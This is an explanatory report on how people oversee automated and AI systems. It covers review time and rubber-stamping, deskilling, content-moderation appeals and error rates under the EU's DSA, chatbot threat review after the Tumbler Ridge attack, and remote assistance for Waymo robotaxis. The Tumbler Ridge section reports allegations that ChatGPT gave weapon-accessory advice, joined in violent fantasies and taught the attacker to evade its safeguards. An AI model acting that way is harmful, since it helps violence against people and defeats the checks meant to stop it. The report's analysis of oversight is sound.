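If three reviewers each spend six hours a day on a daily queue of 1,080 cases, they have one minute per case. If a proper review takes five minutes, the organisation needs fifteen reviewers, or a routing rule that sends the original three only a fifth of the cases. The head scans described earlier take 8 to 14 minutes each, so one radiologist can read about 26 to 45 in six hours.

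In an extreme example, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna refused to pay 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets obtained by ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. That is 100 hours of work in total. Two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Internal records quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* show that one medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Even 160 hours spent on nothing else would have left under ten seconds for each.

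PXDX used rules to match the codes on a claim and predicted nothing about the patient. The case is therefore evidence about hurried approval of an automated result, not about the accuracy of AI. Separate allegations against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concern a prediction tool, so Cigna's figures have no bearing on them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that its doctors had refused payment, not care. Members have sued, The Hospitalist reports, arguing that California rules entitle them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Because a doctor did decide each of these claims, the timing records showed how brief the reviews were, but the name on the denial would not have.

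Reviewers need adequate time, but they may still not use it well. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the notifications continued. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's output because it was so laborious to reconcile with their own readings. Sorting alerts can reduce the burden on doctors, but sometimes only by moving the work to someone else.

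### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make its human operator both more important and less capable. The machine takes over the easy, routine work, and the operator keeps whatever the designers could not automate, including emergencies. An emergency calls for more skill than usual, but the operator now has less practice. Bainbridge suspected that operators in the automated plants of the time were relying on skills they had learned by running the process manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

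Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, and noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least experience of things going wrong.

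Doctors can perform colonoscopies with or without software that marks possible polyps, growths that can become cancerous, so researchers can test whether using the software affects how well doctors work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study, published in 2025, of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas, a common precancerous type of polyp, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the software. The doctors may have lost some skill or vigilance, but the study had no control group, and differences in the patients or the season could account for part of the fall.

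A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
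|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The increase was statistically significant only among inexperienced doctors while they used the software, and it remained so after adjustment for differences between patients. These doctors did not clearly keep the gain afterwards, so the software seems to have helped them but taught them little.

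The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once the software has gone. If so, a hospital that keeps using the software would still face the loss whenever the software failed. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed ran from 24% lower to 12% higher than before, without adjustment for differences between patients, so a modest lasting loss remains possible. Some inexperienced doctors also did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unassisted detection did not decline over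 three years, but it had the same difficulty separating the software's effect from the passage of time.

The evidence on Bainbridge's prediction is therefore mixed for skilled people who start using AI. It is weaker for people who learn a job with AI from the start, because even the inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

Reviewers may also lose the habit of checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes handing over a task, such as recall or detection, from handing over the judgement of whether the result is good enough. That judgement is the reviewer's job. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own experiments that systems giving direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come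 to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

### What an override costs the reviewer

A reviewer who spots an error may still let it through if correcting it is risky or tedious. Suppose the reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability q. Let A be the blame for accepting a wrong output, B the blame for overriding a correct one, and k the trouble of any override, such as writing a justification. A reviewer who considered only these costs would override when

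q > (B + k) ÷ (A + B).

If both kinds of blame are 10 and overriding takes no effort, the reviewer overrides whenever an error is more likely than not. If the paperwork adds a burden of 5, the reviewer has to be more than 75% sure of an error. If managers also excuse anyone who followed the system, so that A drops to 4, the reviewer never overrides, even when certain. Most reviewers also care about the people affected, but the calculation shows how an organisation can discourage overrides without forbidding them. Spatola describes the same pressures in public agencies, where productivity targets and the need for superiors' approval can make it rational to go along with the system.

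According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. The review endorses advice that doctors record their reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. This would keep the paperwork from falling only on those who disagree. But doctors who have to work through cases quickly could end up writing their reasons as automatically as the entries in Bainbridge's log were made.

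Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that research and law focus too much on one person and one machine. On this view, professionals develop and maintain their expertise by dealing with colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect. A confident risk score may make a professional less inclined to ask a colleague and, over time, less tolerant of criticism. Developers need to see how the work is done in practice, and users can help them choose data and monitor the model.

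Banks offers a theory but does not test whether closer relations lead to more corrected errors. The theory fits the Polish job centres, where advisers' relations with their managers mattered more than their formal powers, and the hotline, where staff had heard from a caller. It also suggests an easy check for any workplace, which is whether a reviewer with doubts has someone to ask and time to ask them.

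### Which measures have been tested

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments, finds mixed results overall but lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures with positive effects. Because some trials of cognitive forcing failed, it is better treated as promising for some tasks and reviewers than as a default. Experiments support explanations where they make checking easier, and uncertainty displays as a way to make reviewers accept the AI's advice less often. They also support withholding advice as a partial remedy that needs a check for missed cases. The support for independent evidence and enough time comes mainly from real workplaces and arithmetic, though it is hard to see how a review could work without them.

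Several popular recommendations have not been tested in comparable trials. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) calls for regular practice without AI, like the manual flying that pilots must do, and for reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system. Spatola wants agencies to train staff in how they make decisions, and to test whether they still notice failures after long exposure to a system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose controls for hospitals, including checks on workload and on how often staff follow wrong advice, but say these safeguards still need to be tested. Practice without AI would be among the easiest of these ideas to evaluate, because a hospital could assign some doctors to regular unassisted sessions and compare their detection rates with their colleagues' rates.

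## Moderating sensitive content and conversations

Content moderators work under many of the pressures described above, including little time for each review, long queues and a system that has already decided the easier cases. Their job is to find posts and accounts that break the law or a platform's rules and decide what to do about them. On large platforms, software does most of this work without human involvement. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

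AI companies also use software and reviewers to look for chatbot users who may be planning suicide or an attack. The reviewers may have to decide whether to call the police.

### One post on a large platform

Suppose a woman films her street minutes after an air strike and posts the video on Facebook. The video shows a body for three seconds. In the caption, written in her own language, she names the dead man and asks who will answer for his death. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the steps such a post goes through.

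Software first compares the video with a list of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and Meta typically removes an exact or near-identical copy. The match doesn't depend on the accompanying text, so if supporters of the attack had posted the same clip in celebration and Meta had added it to the list, the software could remove the woman's post too.

If nothing matches, AI models estimate how likely the video is to break each policy. They may leave it alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or select it for human review. The cut-off for automatic removal is a routing rule, and its best setting depends on how bad it is to delete evidence of a war compared with leaving gore on the site.

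Meta's software ranks cases for human review by severity, how fast the content is spreading and the likelihood of a violation, rather than by order of arrival. A video that thousands of people are sharing will reach a reviewer sooner than the same video with ten views.

Human reviewers mainly help by working out why something was posted. People can share the same three-second video to mourn a neighbour, report an attack or gloat over it, and the caption may be the only difference. A reviewer who knows the region may also recognise that the clip comes from a different war, or that an ordinary-looking nickname is a local insult. Platforms can also put a warning screen over a video instead of removing it.

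Slurs raise the same difficulty. A gay man who uses a slur for himself is doing something different from a stranger who posts it under his photograph. Facebook's reviewers may have a tool that highlights slurs used in their region, and pop-up notes that define certain words. These help reviewers notice the word, but they still have to work out who is speaking to whom. TikTok similarly said in its own reporting that some issues are "highly localised" and need deep knowledge of the culture (quoted in Euronews, 2024).

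More complex decisions may need guidance from specialised staff and may take longer. In this case, a specialist might know whether a flag in the background belongs to a banned armed group. If Meta removes the video, the woman can appeal. If Meta upholds its decision, she may be able to go to the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews some of the company's decisions.

The reviewer also marks which policy the post broke, and Meta uses these labels to train its AI and update its list of known violations. If a reviewer wrongly labels the video as glorifying violence and Meta adds it to the list, software may remove every copy, including those posted by journalists. Meta says it reviews an entry again if the pattern of removals and successful appeals looks abnormal, but this safeguard depends on people appealing.

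### The human part in an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act allows a platform to remove a post automatically, but not to decide users' complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to challenge a decision free of charge, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision on the complaint. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* adds that the Act sets no specific rules on how much staff or money a platform must devote to moderation.

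The word "supervision" is open to interpretation. A platform clearly complies if a trained person reads and decides each complaint, but compliance is less clear if software drafts every answer and an employee approves them in batches. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR causes the same problem. Facebook and Instagram took a median of only 0.9 hours to decide complaints in the first half of 2025, but that figure measures the wait for a decision, not the time anyone spent looking at the post.

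KPMG compared audit reports on large platforms and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially complaint handling. In late November 2026, the European Commission accepted Meta's promises to make it easier to report content and challenge decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that wrongful account bans remain an unsolved problem.

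A user who loses an internal complaint can take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms and hears disputes about removed posts, posts left up and suspended accounts (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Davies (2026) reports that it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026.

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counts 14,989 disputes before all out-of-court dispute settlement bodies in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Users with strong cases may be more likely to persist, so this doesn't mean that platforms wrongly reject most complaints. The bodies' decisions are not binding on the platforms.

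### What the transparency reports show

The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 breaks down its EU removals by policy. The last column of the table shows restored posts divided by complaints. This ratio is approximate because some restored posts relate to complaints from an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Restored per 100 complaints |
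|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55 |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,000 | 71% | 41 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 12 |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,000 | 44% | 22 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 16 |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 35 |

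Without spam, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. Software removes few posts on its own for bullying or threats, where much depends on who is talking to whom. Posts are also restored more often in the heavily automated categories. The software may make more mistakes there, or reviewers may be more willing to reverse a machine's decision than a colleague's.

Reversals are common on other platforms too. According to Maynard, in the second half of 2025 TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions users complained about, Instagram 39.9% and Facebook 30.1%. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the DSA took effect.

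Yet TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in that half-year were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. The two figures are compatible if a decision counts as correct whenever nobody overturns it. Rates in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study of eight platforms by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, suggest that TikTok made about 320 million moderation decisions in the EU in those six months. It reversed about 7 million of them, or 2.2%, after complaints. Counting all the rest as correct would give an accuracy of 97.8%, close to the published figure.

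TikTok's earlier reports show how much the definition of an error rate matters. In its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023, TikTok based accuracy on the items users had appealed and reported an error rate of about 6%. In its *DSA Transparency report* for the last quarter of that year, it reported the share of all enforcement decisions that it had overturned, which was 1.4%.

Meta publishes two very different error rates. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in one quarter of 2025, although the number of wrongful removals more than doubled in the fourth quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so about one in eleven or twelve enforcement actions was a mistake. The second figure is more useful to someone whose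 post was removed, because it measures mistakes as a share of enforcement actions rather than of all posts.

None of these rates includes violations that the platform missed. According to Facebook's report, users objected 1.9 million times after the company declined to remove a post they had reported, and it then removed the post in about 190,000 of those cases. These reversals show some of the missed violations, but nobody can count the harmful posts that neither the software nor a user reported.

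Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Facebook later restored 20.6% of the Spanish posts it had removed automatically, but only 6.4% of the Estonian ones. In the following half-year, Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish and three who spoke Estonian. The software might be better at Estonian, but a low reversal rate could also mean that few people were available to notice its mistakes. Meta's combined rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than for any single language on Facebook, presumably because it also covers actions against fake accounts, whose owners seldom ask to have them restored.

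The Danish study found that Facebook and Instagram did not cover one of the EU's 24 official languages, while X, LinkedIn and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. The headcounts are a poor measure of capacity, since some platforms count a multilingual moderator once for each language and few state how many hours people work. The eight platforms also put about 240 million decisions in vague "other" categories. Based on the study's figures, YouTube received about 400,000 complaints in the half-year, but Maynard counts 7 million from the same reporting round.

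Comparisons over time are also difficult. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, about a quarter of the number a year later. The EU introduced standard reporting templates in between, so some of the increase may come from a change in how removals are counted.

### Language models and disputed labels

Older moderation software learned from large sets of labelled posts. A language model can also apply a written policy directly, so a platform can change a rule by editing the text. Researchers usually test these models by comparing their answers with human labels, but people often disagree about how to label a post.

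*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) tested models on social media posts about US elections, using five labels for harmful content. The models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, and a majority vote among different models beat any single one. Agreement shows only that the models are consistent. The five models that checked head scans in the study by Fang and colleagues also made many of the same errors. The human labels were not a neutral standard either, since the annotators' demographic backgrounds measurably affected them.

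Models can also disagree a lot. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting answers on 10 to 20% of the chatbot responses in a set labelled for safety, even when both models came from the same family. The paper estimates that relabelling the set with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. A platform that switches models may therefore apply the same written rules differently.

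*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, 2026) separated posts on which people agreed from posts on which they disagreed. Larger models tended to do best on the agreed posts but often did worse than medium-sized ones on the disputed posts. The models tested, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, are well behind today's best, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. But a test that keeps only posts with a clear consensus would still leave out disputed cases, such as a reclaimed slur or a war video, and so make a model look better than it is.

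One response is to predict which posts people will dispute and send those to a reviewer. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tries this with a small model, GPT-5.4-Nano, on a collection of possible hate speech that preserves each annotator's rating. The method compares five lines of reasoning about the same post and treats low similarity between them as a sign of dispute. The paper tests whether this picks out the quarter of posts where human ratings vary most. It treats that variation as a guide to which posts deserve review, not as proof that a post is ambiguous, because a careless annotator can also produce disagreement. Sending such posts to an expert would waste time.

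### Fewer moderators at Meta and TikTok

Companies are automating content review before these questions are settled. In June 2026, Meta said that AI did half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The *Financial Times* reported a target of more than 90% of the review workload for certain kinds of content (cited in The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*).

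In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta justified its use of AI moderation by saying that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts they should have left up. They also said users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

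Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. A system that does better on millions of simple English posts could still do worse on a few thousand difficult ones in Amharic. Results for each language and for disputed posts would help settle the question, as would knowing who decided what counted as a mistake, since both the AI and the human moderators are judged against that person's labels.

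The number of TikTok moderators covering the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although it rose by 64 in the final half-year. The number of Danish speakers fell from 27 to 11 between 2023 and late 2025. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers as TikTok and Meta turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. TikTok cites the speed and precision of its automated systems. Dismissed moderators are fighting the cuts, and Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, warns that the cuts weaken a safeguard for users.

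Cutting reviewers also leaves fewer people to correct the AI system. Meta's AI learns from reviewers' labels, and people check its accuracy before and after launch. A company could keep a small expert team to do this labelling and checking, but if only one member spoke Maltese, for example, nobody else on the team could give a second opinion on a Maltese post.

### Chatbot conversations about suicide or violence

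A moderator who reviews a post sees something its author chose to show other people. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. The chatbot also takes part in the conversation, so a reviewer may have to judge its replies as well as the user's intentions.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detect that a ChatGPT user may be planning to hurt others, they send the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban the account, and if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said it was not reporting self-harm to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month, it introduced alerts for parents who had linked their account to their teenager's. Trained reviewers check signs of acute distress before the company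 contacts the parents.

Few companies could employ enough people to read every worrying conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Spending five minutes reviewing each person's conversations would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 people working 40-hour weeks. For most adults, help has to come from the chatbot's own response, such as a crisis line number.

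The attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how much can depend on the threshold for telling the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for violent content. Its staff reviewed the account, banned it and considered alerting the police, but decided that the activity did not show a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people, including five pupils (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026).

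OpenAI's software and reviewers had therefore found the right account eight months before the attack. The failure was in the decision not to report it, and the ban did little to make anyone safer. OpenAI later said the attacker had opened a second account. It also told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now report an account like the first one.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The province alleges that the company failed to warn police after flagging the conversations and never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet.

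*How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), an investigation republished from *Mother Jones*, raised a further problem. It alleges that ChatGPT explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot also taught the attacker how to get round its safeguards. The Canadian Press notes that the investigation does not disclose its sources. If the account is accurate, better human review would have been only part of the remedy, because the chatbot should have refused to help.

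If companies reported far more people to the police, most of the reports would be about people who pose no threat, because attackers are rare and many people write violent fiction, vent their anger or describe intrusive thoughts. Suppose reviewers ban 10,000 accounts a year for disturbing talk of violence, and ten of the owners would go on to attack someone. If the reviewers report the 2,000 most worrying accounts, and these include eight of the ten, the other 1,992 reports will be about people who would have hurt nobody. A stricter rule might produce only 100 reports but include just two of the attackers.

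False reports can do serious harm. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone in a mental health crisis, and people who expect one may stop talking about their suicidal thoughts. A company therefore has some reason to treat suicide risk differently from threats to others, and to prefer contacting a crisis line or a trusted relative over the police. But telling a relative is not always safe, for example when a teenager describes abuse at home.

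The police may also know things that would change a reviewer's assessment. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, Canadian police said they had visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. OpenAI's reviewers could see the conversations but not this history. A conversation that looks like fantasy to a reviewer in another country might worry an officer who knows there are guns in the house. This is a reason to let reviewers consult threat-assessment specialists before deciding, so that they have an option between doing nothing and sending officers to someone's door.

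EU law is beginning to cover these services. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). However, the DSA's complaint rule applies to online platforms, so this designation does not in itself give a banned ChatGPT user the right to an appeal with human involvement.

### What the work does to moderators

Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that people object when moderators suffer trauma and also when companies give the work to AI. The harm to moderators is a serious reason to automate. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to reports their lawyers filed in 2024. These moderators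 were suing the company, so they may not be typical.

A survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) found that the more often moderators saw distressing material, the more they reported psychological distress and secondary trauma (symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering). The link was weaker among those who had supportive colleagues and were told that their work mattered. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it cannot prove that the material caused the distress, but the results are consistent with that.

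Changing how images are displayed can reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing content. In a trial with working reviewers at Google, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan (2019) found that showing images in greyscale significantly reduced their emotional impact, but that reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Brandon Dang, Anubrata Das and Matthew Lease found that blurred images that reviewers could partly reveal could reduce the emotional toll without making reviewers slower or less accurate. These measures suit some decisions better than others. A reviewer can often recognise a beheading in greyscale, but may need to see the colours of a flag or uniform to judge the war video.

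Meta says its contracts with outside firms require psychological support, including individual and group sessions and a round-the-clock service. Such support may help, but it comes after the exposure. Automatically removing copies of known material, such as a video of a murder, prevents exposure because nobody has to watch each copy to identify it.

Automation can also give moderators a higher share of distressing material, because software filters out the spam while people still review the threats, the abuse and the footage that software can't interpret. Companies can limit this by rotating moderators between queues and tracking hours of exposure as well as cases completed. If they cut staff faster than the number of difficult cases falls, each remaining moderator will have more of those cases to review.

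## Overriding, escalating and stopping

Interventions that affect more decisions usually need more authority and information. A moderator can restore one wrongly removed video, but only the company can stop its software from removing all the other copies.

| Intervention | Authority needed | Time needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | Permission to disagree with the system | Enough to check the case before the output does harm | The evidence in that case |
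| Escalate the case | Access to an expert or manager who has to answer | Enough for that person to reply while the case waits | What is in doubt and what the reviewer has already checked |
| Take over the task | Control of the task, and the skill to do it | Enough to understand the situation before acting | What the system was doing and what is happening now |
| Restrict the system to certain cases | Power over where and when it runs | Often days, to find the pattern | Which kinds of case go wrong |
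| Suspend it | Power to stop a service that others rely on | Minutes in an emergency | Whether the replacement would be safer |
| Undo its past decisions | Power to reopen closed cases | Weeks or months | Records of whom the system affected, and how |

The people who notice a problem often can't impose the remedy. In late 2025, a school district in Austin, Texas, complained that driverless taxis were illegally passing stopped school buses. It asked the operator, Waymo, to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson (2026), and the district had no power to order the restriction.

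California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can limit the size of an autonomous vehicle company's fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which its cars drive, under rules described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic.

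In *What California regulators want from Waymo*, Nusca (2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year. It had made corrections after similar incidents in May and began bringing the rides back in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Lifting a restriction requires evidence that the fault is gone, which is hard to collect while the system is off the road. Waymo is therefore still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

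A restriction also sacrifices less of any safety benefit than a suspension. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. If that is right, taking every Waymo car off the road could cause injuries, because some passengers would travel in human-driven cars instead. But the figure is the company's own average over all its driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave near roadworks.

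Overriding or stopping a system doesn't help the people it has already harmed. Suppose an employer discovers that for six months its hiring software has marked down applicants with career breaks. To put this right, the employer has to find out which applicants the software scored, which version scored them and whether the score decided the outcome. Most of the jobs will have been filled, so the employer may only be able to offer these applicants an interview for the next vacancy. If it kept only the shortlists, it can't identify the rejected applicants it should contact.

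### A safe place to stop

Switching a system off is safe only if there is an acceptable fallback. The EU AI Act's stop-button provision requires that the system halt safely. A hospital that suspends its scan-reading software can go back to reading scans without it if it still has enough radiologists. An automated insulin pump is harder to stop safely because the patient still needs insulin. A preset dose and an alarm might be a better fallback than no dose.

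Vehicle engineers call such a fallback a minimal risk condition. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to reach one even if no person answers a request for help. The truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of several company letters to US senator Edward Markey.

A safe stop also gives a person time to take over. At 65 miles per hour a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, which is too far for someone who has only just looked at the screen to take over safely. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff may drive a car only as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February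 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

### How remote staff advise a driverless taxi

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars. By late November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, all of which Waymo recalled over the closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 105 people on duty, although Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to.

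Waymo's letter to Markey describes how human agents help its cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, which the system assigns to an available agent certified for that type of request. The agent might confirm what an object is or suggest a path around it, usually within seconds. The car stays in control throughout and can reject the advice. In most cases, it resolves the question itself before the agent replies.

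A senior team based in the United States handles more serious events, including collisions and dealings with the police. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The student reported minor injuries.

Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests, so they are not on the loop in the usual sense. They can help only when the car's software detects that it may need help. As in other systems that use confidence to decide which cases go to a person, an error made with high confidence, such as classifying a closed lane as open, would not trigger a request.

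The agents also make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then sent an agent in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

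The car would have done better to ignore the answer and stay where it was. Its ability to reject advice helps when an agent suggests a path that the car's sensors show is blocked. It offers less protection when the car requests help with something it can't identify, because the car then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

### Why nine people are not enough for 1,000 cars

An operator can estimate how many staff will be busy on average:

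staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

Suppose 1,000 cars each need remote help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. That is 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 8.3 people busy. These figures are invented because none of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey disclosed how often their remote staff step in (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

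Nine people could just about handle the average load, but requests arrive unevenly. When several come in together, a queue forms, and nine people have so little spare capacity that they clear it slowly. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently at random and that most are handled quickly but a few take much longer than a minute.

| Staff on duty | Share of time each is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
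|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 3 seconds |

With nine people, one request in five would wait more than two minutes. Adding three more would almost eliminate the delay, but each person would then be idle for nearly a third of the shift. A manager who sees that idle time as waste and cuts staff will bring the delays back.

Even twelve people are enough only if the cars run into trouble independently. If a citywide problem made each car request help every ten minutes, the requests would keep 100 people busy, and the backlog for twelve would keep growing.

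### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion.

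More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one confused car, but it becomes unsafe when hundreds of cars do it on the same streets. Photographs showed some of the taxis blocking others, and Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately can't work out which cars those are. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

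Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park. It has since given them more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help from remote staff. This shortens the queue by leaving more decisions to the cars, so safety depends on how well they handle those junctions alone. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, when needed, adds staff or makes fewer cars available. This keeps help available to the remaining cars, but only if the company acts before the queue builds up.

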